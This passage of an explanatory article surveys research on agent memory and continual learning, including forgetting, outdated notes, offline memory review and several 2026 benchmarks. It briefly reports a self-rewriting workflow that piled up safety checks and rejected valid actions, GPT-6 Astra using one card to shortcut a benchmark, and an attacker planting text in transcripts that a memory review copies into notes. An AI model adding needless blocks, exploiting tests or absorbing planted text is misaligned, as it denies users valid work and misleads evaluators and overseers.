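- nᵢ is the number of test tasks in group i, so larger groups count for more.

Suppose the web-shop agent learns to handle releases, then refunds, then stock orders:

| | Releases (40 tasks) | Refunds (20 tasks) | Stock orders (20 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| After stage 1 | 80% | – | – |
| After stage 2 | 75% | 60% | – |
| After stage 3 | 70% | 65% | 50% |

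Releases lost 10 points and refunds gained 5, so backward transfer is (40 × −10 + 20 × 5) / 60 = −5 points. The calculation leaves out stock orders because no later stage could have affected them. A negative value indicates forgetting. A value near zero can mean that the agent kept what it learned or that it never learned anything. Ke and colleagues therefore also report forward transfer, which measures how much learning at each stage improves that stage's new tasks.

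### Learning new tasks at the expense of old ones

In *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?*, Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) looked for such losses in agents that change their own workflows, skills, weights or written memory. In the memory experiment, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 nano kept a list of strategies for solving maths problems. They built it from 30 training problems each in counting and probability, prealgebra, and number theory. They then moved on to geometry, where they added, revised and deleted notes in the same kind of list.

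Average accuracy on the three old areas was 83.9% before geometry and 81.6% afterwards, although the weights had not changed. When the system protected notes that had repeatedly led to solutions the agent judged correct, accuracy was 83.3%. These differences are small for a test with 200 old problems and a single random seed, so chance may account for part of them. The comparison also lacks an agent without notes, so it doesn't show how much of the notes' benefit was lost. A 2.3-point drop would be most of that benefit if the notes had raised accuracy by 3 points, but a small part of it if they had raised accuracy by 20.

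In the skills experiment, the agent could keep at most 30 written problem-solving procedures, and the system deleted the least-used ones when the store was full. As the agent moved from algebra to geometry to number theory, it used procedures for the current subject more often, so the system deleted older ones that were still correct. In the end, GPT-5 nano solved 84.3% of algebra problems, compared with 85.9% when the system merged similar procedures and protected the proven ones.

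Yu and colleagues found the largest difference in workflows, the sequences of steps and prompts that an agent follows. A program built on GPT-5.1 repeatedly rewrote a customer-service workflow to improve it on complex tasks. In a second version, the rewrites had to preserve the original's goals and output rules. This protected workflow handled 52.8% of simple tasks and 33.4% of complex ones, compared with 41.8% and 23.9% for the unprotected one, which had accumulated so many safety checks that it sometimes rejected valid actions.

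The team also gives a formula for how much learning a new task damages performance on old ones. Suppose an agent's settings are already the best for its old tasks, and a small update changes them by −ηg, where g is the slope of the error on the new task and η is the step size. The error on the old tasks then rises by about (η²/2) · gᵀHg, where H describes how sharply that error increases in each direction. An update is nearly harmless if it changes only what the old tasks don't depend on. The derivation works for weights, which training can adjust by tiny amounts, but it is only an analogy for written memory, because deleting a sentence from a diary is not a tiny change.

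### More tools and helpers

An agent can also get worse at old tasks even when its notes haven't changed. Ke and colleagues tested this with 802 tasks from business software and general computer work, arranged into 17 sequences of three to six stages. Each stage enlarged the harness by adding tools, skills (written procedures), or specialist agents to which a lead agent could delegate work, while keeping everything the old tasks needed. In one version of the test, the agent started each stage with no memory, so lost or outdated notes can't explain a decline.

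The worst average backward transfer was −5.3% for added tools, −4.0% for added skills, and −34.7% for added agents. (The paper's introduction gives larger drops of 12.1%, 13.8% and 46.4%, probably for individual sequences.) These are relative changes, so −34.7% would reduce a success rate of 10% to about 6.5%. In the setting with the 34.7% loss, OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running on the now dated GPT-5, solved only 4.2% of all tasks with every specialist available. The percentage therefore depends on a handful of solved tasks and could easily change in another run.

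To explain the losses, the researchers compared which specialists the lead agent called on the business tasks before and after the pool grew. The selection had changed by 25% on tasks the agent could no longer solve and by 13% on tasks it still solved. The agent had mostly stopped calling specialists it needed, rather than calling irrelevant new ones. In the web shop, for example, a lead agent might stop calling the payments specialist after ten new specialists are added.

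A larger harness can sometimes help. A simple GPT-5 agent solved 30.2% of the business tasks with the full catalogue of tools and 26.0% with only the tools listed as necessary for each task. It used almost three times as many tokens with the full catalogue.

Ke and colleagues also let agents carry notes and other changes from stage to stage. Results varied by setting, and remembering old tasks often conflicted with learning new ones. GEPA, which rewrites the agent's instructions after feedback, had positive backward transfer as tools were added, but its forward transfer on the general computer tasks was −28.5%. Adding tool descriptions to ReasoningBank's lessons lowered its success rate on the business tasks from 36.9% to 30.3%.

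The benchmark only adds things, but in real use a service may also change its rules, as the web shop's payment service did when it began to require a header. A note written before such a change still passes the checks for preservation, access and utilization, but using it makes the result worse.

### When a trusted fact changes

In *TEPA*, Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) tested whether outdated notes can be worse than none. Their simulated agent had to choose a tool for each task and could remember which tools had worked. Each run had 160 tasks in four phases of 40. The right choices were stable in the first phase, changed slightly in the second, reversed in the third, and returned to the original ones in the fourth. The agent wasn't told about the phases and learned of a change only through failures. The team did 50 runs and repeated the test with programs that opened real data files.

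These are the success rates during the reversal:

| Method | Treatment of old notes | Simulated tools | Real files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Append-only | Keeps all of them active | 0.210 | 0.203 |
| Last-write-wins | Replaces a note only after a new success | 0.210 | 0.203 |
| No memory | – | 0.309 | 0.298 |
| Reactive forgetting | Clears the memory after a failure | 0.796 | 0.771 |
| TEPA | Deactivates only the contradicted note | 0.950 | 0.950 |

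With append-only memory, the agent kept choosing tools that used to work and did about a third worse than with no memory. Last-write-wins did no better because it replaced an old note only after a new tool succeeded, and the old note kept leading the agent back to the old tool. With TEPA, the agent failed an average of two tasks in 40, mostly right after the change.

TEPA stores each note under a key, which identifies the question it answers, and counts how often later evidence supports the note (s) or contradicts it (f). It estimates the note's reliability as

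q = (s + 1) / (s + f + 2)

The system deactivates the note if q falls below 0.3 after at least five observations, or if the success rate over recent observations falls below 0.34. It moves the note to an archive and can restore it if the facts change back.

The web shop shows why the rule about recent observations matters. Suppose the Orsay team has answered six questions about the payment service, so the note naming Orsay has q = 7/8. After the handover, Orsay stops answering, and q falls below 0.3 only after 16 failures. If the recent record covers the last three attempts, two failures are enough, because the success rate is then one in three.

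Zhou and colleagues also state when memory becomes harmful. Let ξ be the probability that an outdated note reaches the agent, η the probability that the agent then follows it, and b the benefit of the notes that are still correct. The agent does worse with memory than without it if ξη > b. For example, if the Orsay note turns up in 60% of runs and the agent follows it in half of those, it spoils 30% of runs. Memory is then harmful overall if the correct notes help in only 20% of runs.

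The reversal tests used fixed programs in place of a language model. They show what happens to an agent that trusts its notes, but not how often a real model would trust them. A capable model might notice after one failure that something had changed. However, Turowski's test with Qwen2.5-7B showed that an outdated statement can mislead a language model even when the current one is beside it.

TEPA's advantage also depends on the kind of change. When a stream of text stated the new facts directly, TEPA and simply overwriting the old value both scored 0.890, while append-only memory scored 0.583. The sentence "the Lyon team has taken over the payment service" states a change in this way, and the dated links in a graph can record it. In a test of changing user preferences, TEPA with an extra validation step did no better overall than having no memory. It did worse than append-only memory on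 questions that combined several facts (0.040 against 0.080) and on a very long text (0.000 against 0.350), though these tests had at most 100 questions.

The method also needs to recognise when two notes answer the same question. In the reversal tests, the keys came from a fixed scheme. When 20% of them were corrupted, TEPA's score fell to 0.777, still the best. Diary entries have no such scheme, so a model would have to work out that "the Orsay team runs the payment service" and "ask Lyon about payment errors" conflict.

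### Reviewing notes between tasks

An agent in the middle of a release has little time to look for contradictions in old notes. A separate process can look for them between tasks by rereading the transcripts and notes, and then rewrite the notes. Developers call this offline review or "dreaming".

An early version of the idea appeared in *Sleep-time Compute* (2025), which 机器之心 attributes to researchers at the company Letta and at UC Berkeley. They let a model work on the background to a problem before it received the question. This preparation improved its accuracy when it had a limited number of tokens for answering. The prepared model also did better than one that used the same number of tokens on several independent attempts. When the token limit was high, ordinary reasoning was slightly better. These limits didn't count the tokens spent on preparation, so the method moves work to idle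 time and saves computing only if the preparation helps with enough later questions.

That study prepared a model for questions about a text it already had. Reviewing an agent's memory also requires deciding which notes are true. In May 2026, Anthropic announced a feature that reviews agents' memory. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic is letting Claude agents ‘dream’* (2026) describes it as a way for agents to identify recurring mistakes, and Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) describes it as a scheduled process that looks for patterns across sessions and updates the memory. The developer supplies the existing memory and 1 to 100 past sessions, and the process writes its results to a separate copy.

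Take again the case in which the web-shop agent copies the Orsay team's name from an old wiki page on 4 May. A review that night could go as follows:

1. The model rereads the transcripts of recent sessions and the notes from them.
2. It compares each note with its source. The note of 4 May comes from a wiki page last edited in March, while the transcript of 2 May contains the Lyon team's own announcement.
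3. It corrects the note to name Lyon, and adds a warning that the wiki page is out of date.
4. It merges duplicates. If the agent wrote about the version header after three releases, one rule with links to the three entries is enough.
5. It prunes notes that no longer matter, such as "the test server is down this afternoon".
6. It promotes the header rule to the part of the memory that the harness loads at the start of every session.

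Promotion solves the earlier access problem because the agent doesn't have to know that there is something to search for. During review, the model must also keep moving details out of the part of memory that holds promoted entries, to keep it short.

*CogniFold* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes automatic maintenance of this kind for a graph. New evidence strengthens existing concepts, and the system merges concepts whose embeddings are similar enough. All links weaken with time, and the system connects isolated concepts to their nearest neighbours. The original events stay in the graph word for word, and the system can return to an earlier snapshot if an update fails.

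No language model checks each step of these operations, so they take little compute but are risky for facts that change. "Orsay runs the payment service" and "Lyon runs the payment service" are very similar. If they are merged, the concept the agent has used more often absorbs the other's links, and that would probably be Orsay. Weakening links by age doesn't separate true facts from false ones either, since the header rule is older than the news about Lyon and both are correct.

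### A wrong note at Mount Moon

机器之心 describes a case from Anthropic's Pokémon experiment in which review repaired a harmful note. To make progress, the player has to go through Mount Moon, a group of caves with an entrance in the west and an exit in the east. A ledge near the entrance, which the player can drop down but not climb, leads back to the road the player came from. Claude used a nearby Pokémon Center, where players heal their team, as a landmark. The Center is on the western side, before the caves, but Claude wrote in its notes that it was on the eastern side.

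When Claude next left the building, it concluded that it had crossed Mount Moon and recorded it as finished. A few steps later it dropped off the ledge. Its navigation tool didn't show the drop, so Claude decided it had walked too far west and still believed it had crossed the mountain.

Anthropic then ran a review on the memory folder with the error. Claude compared the notes with the transcripts, found the mistake and rewrote the notes. After that, it walked straight back to Mount Moon and eventually reached Cerulean City on the other side. In the run that kept the wrong note, Claude fell back to the earlier road three times. After the third fall, it wrote that it should stop going in circles, and received an automatic reply to continue. It retreated to the previous town for supplies and never reached Cerulean City.

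Claude found the note in the store and used it, so a better search would not have helped and might have made Claude more confident. The note also affected how Claude interpreted new evidence, since Claude explained the fall in a way that fitted the note. The transcript was useful because it recorded what had happened on the way to the building, independently of what Claude later believed.

This case shows that a review can find a false note and that correcting it can free a stuck agent, but not how often that happens. The account describes only one run with each version of the notes. If the notes made no difference and each run had a 50% chance of success, this outcome would still occur a quarter of the time. Claude's own explanations during the failed run are stronger evidence than the outcome, because they match the error in its notes. But Anthropic chose a folder it knew contained a mistake,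 so the case gives no information about how many correct notes a review might spoil.

A better test would start many runs from the same saved game. Some would use the original notes, some the reviewed notes, and some the original notes with only the wrong line corrected by hand. Comparing the last two groups would show whether the review's other changes helped or did harm.

### Costs and new errors

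During a review, the model has to read a lot to find a few mistakes. For one hundred sessions of 200,000 tokens each, it reads 20 million tokens before it rewrites anything. A developer can schedule reviews less often, but wrong notes then stay in use for longer. With a weekly review, the false note of 4 May would probably still have been in memory when the checkout release failed the next day.

The transcripts also limit what a review can correct. If the teams agreed on the handover in a phone call, the agent's transcripts may contain only the outdated wiki page, and the review would confirm the wrong team. A company may also have deleted old transcripts for legal reasons. If an attacker has planted text in a transcript, the review may copy it into the notes.

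Reviewing agents can damage notes while organising them. In Anthropic's wiki, several agents wrote to one shared table of contract terms and overwrote each other's entries, so the wiki initially left out important terms. A legal briefing based on it covered only 41 of the 57 facts the graders were looking for. Under rewritten instructions, a single agent wrote the page for each contract and quoted the terms word for word, and the briefings improved.

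The instructions for a review can cause it to remove useful notes. An example in Anthropic's documentation tells the model to concentrate on coding style preferences and "ignore one-off debugging notes". That is reasonable for many projects, but it would also tell the model to ignore the web shop's entry about the version header.

Writing the review's results to a separate copy of the memory makes these errors easier to catch. A developer can run the same old tasks with both versions, as in a test of backward transfer, and keep the new one only if the agent does at least as well with it. The tasks have to include rare problems such as the missing header, or a review that deletes the header rule will pass the test.

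## Whether written memory makes agents learn: the test results

Testers run the same agent on the same tasks twice, once keeping its memory and once wiping it before every task, and attribute only the difference in results to the memory. They need both runs because a success rate alone doesn't show whether the memory helped. On 5 May, for example, the web-shop agent may fix the checkout release quickly because it has read its diary entry about the version header. But if the error message names the missing header, an agent with no diary would be just as quick.

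### Memory kept or wiped

Most benchmarks don't allow this comparison because, as Snorkel AI, which helped build one of the newer tests, points out, they treat each task as a separate episode. Comparing an agent's early results with its later ones is a poor substitute, since the later tasks may be harder. *Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) gave agents puzzles that came back several times. An agent that kept no memory used more of its allowance on returning puzzles than on puzzles it was seeing for the first time, by 3 to 16 percentage points depending on the model. If that agent had kept a diary, a tester might have wrongly attributed the increase to the diary.

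Comparing different agents is no better, because a strong model can score well without learning anything. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, therefore compare each agent with itself and express the difference as a share of what it could still gain:

normalised gain = (r_kept − r_wiped) / (r_max − r_wiped)

Here r is the average score and r_max is the highest possible score. An agent that scores 40 without memory and 55 with it, out of 100, has a normalised gain of 15/60, or 25%.

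Turning off the memory feature may not be enough to keep information from earlier sessions out of the wiped run. In *SCLATE* (2026), one model recovered procedural rules from earlier sessions without any memory system, by calling a tool that other models rarely used. Lenton and colleagues deleted everything the harness had written, including its temporary files, before each puzzle.

Even with this control, "learning" can mean three things. The simplest is repeating a known task more efficiently, as when the web-shop agent reruns the exact release that failed on 3 March. A saved solution is enough for that, and Reflexion's retries were all of this kind. The second is handling a new instance of a known task, such as the checkout release of 5 May, which requires a rule that still holds when the details differ. The hardest is improving at tasks the agent has never seen. If the warehouse service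 starts to reject calls for an unrelated reason, the header rule is useless, and the agent benefits only if its experience has made it better at tracing such faults in general.

### Puzzles that come back

Continual-ARC measures the second and third kinds separately. It uses puzzles from ARC, a test François Chollet introduced in 2019. Each puzzle has a hidden rule that turns one grid of coloured cells into another, for example by drawing diagonal lines from every coloured cell. The solver must work out the rule from a few demonstrations.

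The agent gets eight puzzles for each of 25 rules. Puzzles for the same rule come in bursts, sometimes with more than 100 other puzzles in between. The input grid is new every time, so the agent can't reuse a saved answer, but it could reuse a saved rule. Each puzzle comes with an identifier for the rule that applies.

The agent gets one penalty point for each demonstration it requests and one for each wrong answer, up to eight of each, and the full 16 if it doesn't solve the puzzle. An agent that requests three demonstrations and gives one wrong answer before solving the puzzle gets 4 points, or 25% of the maximum. An agent that remembers the rule can answer correctly at once and get no penalty points.

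After these 200 puzzles, Lenton and colleagues froze the agent's memory and gave it two tests. One had 100 new inputs for the 25 familiar rules, and the other had 100 rules the agent had never met. They report the share of feedback saved:

S = (U₀ − U) / U₀

U is the average share of the budget that the agent used, and U₀ is the share it used with its memory wiped. One agent used 4.6% with its memory and 17.7% without it, a reduction of (17.7 − 4.6)/17.7, or 74%.

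The main experiments used a harness called prime-agent with two models, the small Qwen3.5-9B and the much stronger GLM-5.3 Flash. For comparison, the team also built two simple memories that don't use the harness. One saves each demonstration the model pays for and shows it again for free when the puzzle returns. The other, a program library, prompts the model to write a Python program for each rule, stores the program if it reproduces the demonstrations, and runs it automatically next time.

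| Share of feedback saved (%) | Qwen, familiar rules | Qwen, new rules | GLM, familiar rules | GLM, new rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saved demonstrations | 37 | −1 | 44 | −2 |
| Automatic program library | 65 | 3 | 81 | 5 |
| Agent's notes, default instructions | −1 | −1 | 12 | 0 |
| Agent's notes, told to save checked programs | 3 | −1 | 74 | 7 |
| GLM's notes, both models told about programs | 34 | −5 | – | – |
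| Training Qwen's weights | 57 | 29 | – | – |

In the two columns for new rules, only the 29% from weight training is clearly above zero. With default instructions, both models saved less by writing notes than the simple program did by keeping the demonstrations.

GLM's default notes were slightly better than this single run suggests. Over three runs from scratch, they saved 25% on familiar rules and 8% on new ones. Both savings are larger than chance would explain, although the team needed dozens of extra plays of the second test to establish the 8%.

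### Why the default notes saved so little

Lenton and colleagues also ran a stronger model, GPT-6 Luna, in three harnesses: prime-agent, hermes-agent and openclaw. None of the three saved a measurable amount with its default instructions, though the model was told in all three that the puzzles would return and that it would lose a point for each demonstration.

The three harnesses failed for different reasons. In prime-agent, an entry disappears at the end of the session unless the agent marks it as global. GPT-6 Luna never did so in 600 sessions, so every puzzle began with an empty store. With hermes-agent, the model loaded its saved skills on nearly every return, but these mostly held general advice on method, which didn't reduce the cost. In openclaw, a scheduled review can promote a note to a file loaded in every session, but only after the agent has found the note through several different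 searches. No note qualified. This result is weaker evidence than the others, because the team had left openclaw's memory search unconfigured and most searches failed. A shorter run with working search also showed no measurable benefit.

GLM did save its rules in prime-agent, but the right rule seldom reached the model, which is the case Lorica describes. The agent used 10.6% of the budget when the right rule reached the model and 23.7% when it didn't, about as much as with its memory wiped.

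The team then added a message after each puzzle telling the agent to record anything that might help next time. With GPT-6 Luna, prime-agent's saving on familiar rules rose to 42%. The savings for hermes-agent (18%) and openclaw (7%) could have been due to chance. In openclaw, the model wrote plenty of notes, many of them named after a particular puzzle, but it almost never opened the relevant note when that puzzle came back.

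### One checked program per puzzle

More specific instructions worked much better. They told the agent to write a program for each rule, check it against the demonstrations, store it in a named folder, and look there first when the puzzle returned. GPT-6 Luna then saved between 62% and 72% in all three harnesses. The agents whose memory was wiped had the same instructions, so the saving comes from keeping the programs and not just from better advice on how to play.

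A program has two advantages over a written note. The agent can test it before saving it, and can run it later without working out the rule again. A written rule helps only if the model relies on it rather than requesting another demonstration to make sure, which the note was supposed to make unnecessary. The web-shop agent could do the same by saving a script that checks for the version header before a release, along with the diary entry explaining why.

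These instructions had no measurable effect on Qwen, which often failed to produce a reply the harness could read. In another experiment, GLM played all the puzzles and wrote the notes and programs for Qwen to use. When only GLM had the instructions, Qwen still saved almost nothing and opened the right program seven times in the last 50 puzzles. When Qwen also had the instructions, it opened the right program in 30 of the last 50, and its saving on familiar rules reached 34%.

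Even then, Qwen's limited access to the files was reducing its saving on familiar rules. When Lenton and colleagues put all 71 of GLM's saved files, about 89,000 tokens, into Qwen's context window for every puzzle, that saving rose to 64%, about as much as weight training achieved. The saving on new rules was 2%, which is indistinguishable from zero. They also had GLM write Qwen a letter of advice meant to help as much as possible, including on unseen puzzles, but the letter didn't help with new rules either.

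### Why the programs didn't help with new rules

A program that solves one puzzle usually won't solve another, but the puzzles' rules share parts. The generators build all 400 rules in ARC's training set from 160 small functions, and an agent that collected such functions might need fewer demonstrations to solve new puzzles.

The team told GLM to keep small, general functions in a shared file and build each solution from them. By the end, the file held 75 functions and all 25 saved programs used it. But 21 of the programs each called a single function containing the whole solution, and only one function appeared in more than one program. GLM was in effect still storing one complete program per puzzle, and there were no measurable savings on new rules.

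The researchers then gave GLM 131 of the original functions, shown in full at the start of each puzzle. It used them in fewer than a tenth of the puzzles and again saved nothing. This is evidence about GLM's habits more than about what such a library could do for a model that used it. The possible saving was also limited, because demonstrations made up most of the cost on new rules, and the agent needs at least one to learn the rule.

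*ArcMemo* (2025) tests a memory designed for this purpose on the same family of puzzles. The memory stores abstract concepts instead of complete solutions, and starts with material from 160 solutions written by people. An agent in Continual-ARC starts without such material, so it has to discover the useful parts as well as apply them.

### Training the weights

The 29% saving on new rules came from DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, a method in which a weaker model learns to imitate a stronger one. The procedure repeats four steps:

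1. Qwen plays a puzzle with its current weights.
2. For each situation that Qwen got into, GLM writes the reply it would have given.
3. Training adjusts a LoRA module, a small add-on to Qwen's weights, to make GLM's replies more likely.
4. Qwen plays later puzzles with the adjusted module.

Because Qwen plays the games, GLM's corrections cover the mistakes Qwen actually makes. GLM could read a page of playing advice that Qwen never saw. Training used all the games so far each time, much like the replay of old examples described earlier. Perhaps for that reason, the team found no measurable forgetting of puzzles that Qwen hadn't practised for a long time.

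Qwen solved 13 to 26 of the 100 unseen puzzles per attempt at the test before training, and 47 to 52 afterwards. Some of the improvement came from learning to operate the harness, since the untrained model solved about 31 without one. Some came from the advice, because an untrained Qwen that could read GLM's page solved 22 to 33. But neither explains the whole improvement, so training seems to have made Qwen better at the puzzles themselves. Some of the test puzzles had influenced the choice of training settings, but leaving those puzzles out only lowers the saving from 29% to 27%.

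The comparison still involves more than the difference between notes and weights. Qwen trained on 21,047 of GLM's replies, including their reasoning. These replies totaled 21.3 million tokens, 162 times what Qwen's context window could hold, while the notes condensed similar experience into a few dozen files. The training took 263 hours of processor time on high-end chips and cost about $1,250, mostly for the chips.

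Qwen also learned from GLM, which was already much better at the puzzles. GLM solved well over 90% of the unseen ones in the same harness with its memory wiped and its weights unchanged. After training, Qwen had closed less than half of the gap between them. The experiment is good evidence that weight updates can transfer general skill from a strong model to a weak one, but much weaker evidence that an agent can acquire such skill from its own experience, as the web-shop agent would need to.

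Lenton and colleagues tried two methods closer to that. In one, Qwen learned only from whether it had solved each puzzle, and it stopped improving after a few early successes. In the other, Qwen used GLM's moves as hints for training itself. It often treated the hint as a move it had already made, learned to repeat that mistake, and performed worse than before.

### Longer tasks with hidden regularities

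ARC puzzles are deliberately unlike ordinary work. Continual Learning Bench has six tasks that are more realistic, including working on a codebase, forecasting sales, predicting disease outbreaks and playing poker. Each task is a sequence of problems that share something the agent can discover only by working on them. Two or three experts in the field checked each task.

One task gives the agent 40 questions about a database of product reviews with obscure column names. A column called "vrf" records whether a purchase was verified, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for other product groups. The agent can run up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and its score is the share of those queries it doesn't use. Halfway through, the tables get new names and some columns change format, so part of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

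Asawa and colleagues compared several kinds of memory. The simplest keeps the whole history in the context window. Another is a notepad that the model rewrites at every step. The team also tested Mem0 and ACE, the item-by-item list from *Agentic Context Engineering*. The coding agents Claude Code (with Claude Sonnet 4.6) and Codex (with GPT-5.4) worked in one long conversation that the software summarized when it got too long. These are the normalised gains over the same system without its history:

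| Normalised gain (%) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole history | 25.4 | 20.1 | 6.2 |
| Notepad | 18.2 | 7.8 | 9.4 |
| Mem0 | – | 20.2 | – |
| ACE | – | 8.6 | – |
| Coding agent | 23.9 | 14.6 | – |

According to the paper's summary, keeping the whole history beats dedicated memory systems, but the table only partly supports this. With GPT-5.4, Mem0 matched the whole history at nearly identical cost. With Gemini, the notepad did better than the whole history, although the margins of error overlap. ACE most clearly did worse. With the same model, it gained less than half as much as the whole history and cost more than three times as much ($62.80 per run against $18.40). Every system gained something, but none achieved more than about a quarter of the possible improvement.

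The gains also varied greatly between tasks. With Sonnet 4.6 and the whole history, they were large in sales forecasting and in mapping which radio channels were in use, but close to zero in poker, the codebase task and the disease task. In the disease task, the systems seemed to follow misleading correlations. Agents also tended to keep wrong early conclusions after feedback contradicted them.

An agent can keep everything only while it all fits in the model's context window, as it does here because each task has only tens of problems. The comparison therefore shows how much the other memories lose, but it doesn't show that a developer could do without them.

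### Plasticity and stability

Asawa and colleagues split each gain into stability and plasticity. Stability is the gain on the first problem after a task's conditions change, when the agent has no feedback on the new conditions and can rely only on what it already knows. Plasticity is the gain on the problems that follow. In the web shop, the first release after the payment service changes would test stability, and later releases would test plasticity.

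With Sonnet 4.6, the notepad had the most stable learning, but the whole history and Claude Code adapted better to new information. ACE and the whole history with GPT-5.4 had almost no stability, so most of their gain came from repeated exposure to the same conditions and disappeared when those conditions changed. Two memories with the same overall gain could therefore suit different jobs.

AgentCL, another benchmark from 2026, also reports these quantities separately and adds generalisation. According to Lenton and colleagues' comparison of benchmarks, it tests agents on coding, research and simple instruction-following tasks, then repeats the same tasks unchanged. An agent could therefore do better the second time by remembering answers.

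### Which models write useful notes

Anthropic used the database task for the note-taking experiment described earlier. Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 lost most of the benefit when instructed to record only failures, probably because they learn less from a failed query, which shows only that one query was wrong, than from a successful one, which confirms how the tables work. 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic 揭秘 Claude 智能体记忆架构*, adds that Opus 5 was the first model to complete the cycle from error to checked rule. Its memory files also held previous answers and warnings about traps in the task. The newer Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 also gained substantially from their notes.

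The detailed instructions that greatly increased the saving in Continual-ARC explained how to check a solution and where to find it again. Roughly the same help nearly doubled the score of the older Sonnet 4.6. "Record only failures", by contrast, excludes useful information. Whether an instruction helps probably depends on whether it is better than the model's own judgement for that task, and newer models' judgement is harder to improve on.

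*SCLATE* reports results on MetaClaw, another multi-session test, for ten models with ten combinations of harness and memory over 346 rounds. Harnesses always scored higher with memory than without it. But adding a separate memory product to a harness that already had its own memory lowered the score in 11 of 50 cases, eight of them with Hermes. The rules that agents carried over in MetaClaw were procedures that are easy to write down in a sentence, which could explain why ordinary notes worked there and not on puzzles that require an exact transformation of a grid.

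### A second attempt after feedback

In the simpler test in *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), agents attempt 120 tasks, receive feedback, and submit again. Averaged over six models, the share of tasks completed in full rose by about 5 percentage points with the harness Hermes-Agent and 2 points with OpenClaw. Hermes-Agent used almost twice as many tokens on the second attempt. Some models barely improved with either harness, and with OpenClaw the model DeepSeek V4 Pro did slightly worse at most levels.

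These gains don't measure memory alone, because the agent also gets feedback and a second chance, and might improve without lasting notes. The agent also repeats the same task, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean that it would do better on a related one.

### Practice at an obscure board game

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, uses *Earthborne Rangers* to test whether agents improve over many hours of practice. Models are unlikely to have learned this card-based adventure game in training because it is obscure. The agent plays the first five days of the campaign repeatedly and can achieve up to 21 objectives each time. It can take notes, and only its last few playthroughs count toward its score.

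At the launch in July 2026, agents' scores stayed flat over as many as 30 playthroughs. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) traces this to two weaknesses. First, agents badly handled fatigue, the game's form of damage, which shortens the day by removing cards from the player's deck. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both took 2.1 points of fatigue per round, compared with 0.6 for an expert and 3.5 for random play. Second, agents tried few different decks, even though the choice of deck can double the achievable score.

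Even a guide containing everything an experienced player could think of helped the models achieve only 2 to 3.5 more objectives, well short of the expert's 20. A more explicit set of instructions later had a larger effect, which suggests that part of the difficulty lay in applying advice, as with Qwen and GLM's programs.

Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* now compares agents given ten playthroughs with agents given two, which must score at once. At the time of an outside audit in July, the difference was either indistinguishable from zero or negative. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 was gaining five objectives from the extra practice in one setting, and other leading models were gaining two or three. Epoch AI has found that more capable models take better notes and learn more from practice.

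Overall scores have also risen. GPT-6 Astra's average score passed that of the median person in a group of 13 who played under similar conditions, and some of its runs matched the best of the group. Astra at first scored even higher by using a single card that let it avoid much of the game's difficulty. It got a perfect score in over half its attempts this way, according to Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou*, a page listing that researcher's reports. The best human player had used the card too, but Epoch AI has since banned it because finding one trick is a poor measure of learning in general.

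In Epoch AI's comparison, both agents may take notes, and the software also summarizes their earlier play when the context window fills up. The comparison therefore doesn't purely test keeping memory against wiping it, and the extra objectives come from practice with notes and summaries together. The auditors suggested turning each off separately, which Epoch AI considered impractical for such long games. The auditors also found that agents left contradictions and irrelevant anecdotes in their notes, so reviewing the notes better might raise the scores further. Still, the change from July to October is strong evidence that the launch result is not a fixed limit of written memory.

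### External memory or new weights

Some researchers and developers, such as Jiménez Gutiérrez and Kumar, think external memory can provide most of an agent's continual learning. Dorovatas, Schwerin and 22 colleagues, many of them specialists in continual learning, also make memory central in *Modular Memory is the Key to Continual Learning Agents* (2026). The results from Epoch AI and Anthropic favour this view, since newer models clearly benefit more from a folder of notes than older ones do.

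The disagreement is partly about what counts as memory. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic's definition excludes changes to the model's weights, anything learned within a single conversation, and anything carried over in an automatic summary. By that definition, the best system in Continual Learning Bench has no memory, because it only continues the same conversation.

*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* argues for external memory but acknowledges that it doesn't remove the trade-off between stability and plasticity. The trade-off moves from the model's weights to memory search, because an agent that saves everything learns quickly but makes its store harder to search. The paper proposes judging larger memories by how much they improve the agent's work for a fixed amount of computing. Few of the tests above do this. Continual-ARC, for instance, records computing use but leaves it out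 of its scores.

Lenton and colleagues disagree. They expect harnesses to stay small and serve mainly to train the model inside, rather than accumulate ever more files. Their best evidence is an experiment in which Qwen was given all of GLM's files. Qwen matched the trained model on familiar rules, so it could read and use the files, but it gained nothing on new rules, a problem that more storage or better search would not have fixed.

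Defenders of external memory can point out that Qwen is a small model and that GLM's own default notes brought a modest gain on new rules. The researchers say that stronger models might need less guidance. Nobody trained GLM's weights on its own games, so the experiment can't show whether a strong model would gain more from training or from notes. The researchers also had a stake in the question, because the first author's employer builds agent systems, though not any of the three harnesses that did badly.

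The disagreement matters less for the web shop, because most of what the agent lacks is local information, such as the header and the name of the Lyon team. A capable model already knows how to trace a failed release, and a note can supply the local details. Weight updates are more attractive when the model is weak at the task itself, as Qwen was with the puzzles, and when the skill is hard to put into words.

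### Training on stored experience

The two approaches can also be combined by training on written records. DAgger, for example, saves every game and trains on the whole collection. Lenton and colleagues mention another example, Self-Direction, in which a model writes reflections on its work that are then trained into a LoRA module. So far, it has been tested only on tasks that recur at most three times.

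More varied experience appears to help such systems. When one copy of Qwen served two users with different puzzles, its saving on new rules rose from 29% to 40%. With four users it was 39%, partly because the training schedule tended to stop before covering all the new games. Retraining from the beginning on the same records raised the figure to 46%. This would have been impossible with only the trained weights, which is a practical reason to keep the records after training on them.

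When users share weights, what the model learns from one customer's records could also leak to another. A private diary avoids this risk, and Continual-ARC doesn't test for it. Training on the records also gives up one of the diary's main advantages, which is that a wrong entry is easy to correct.

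## What diaries and graphs let people trace, and what they miss

Correcting a wrong entry is easy only once someone has found it, usually by starting from a bad decision and working back to the notes behind it. Good decisions can be traced in the same way. Suppose that on 5 May the web-shop agent finds the version header in place, rules it out as the cause, and writes to the Lyon team. The shop's manager asks why it chose Lyon. With complete records, a developer can work backwards:

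1. The transcript contains the message to Lyon and the model call that produced it.
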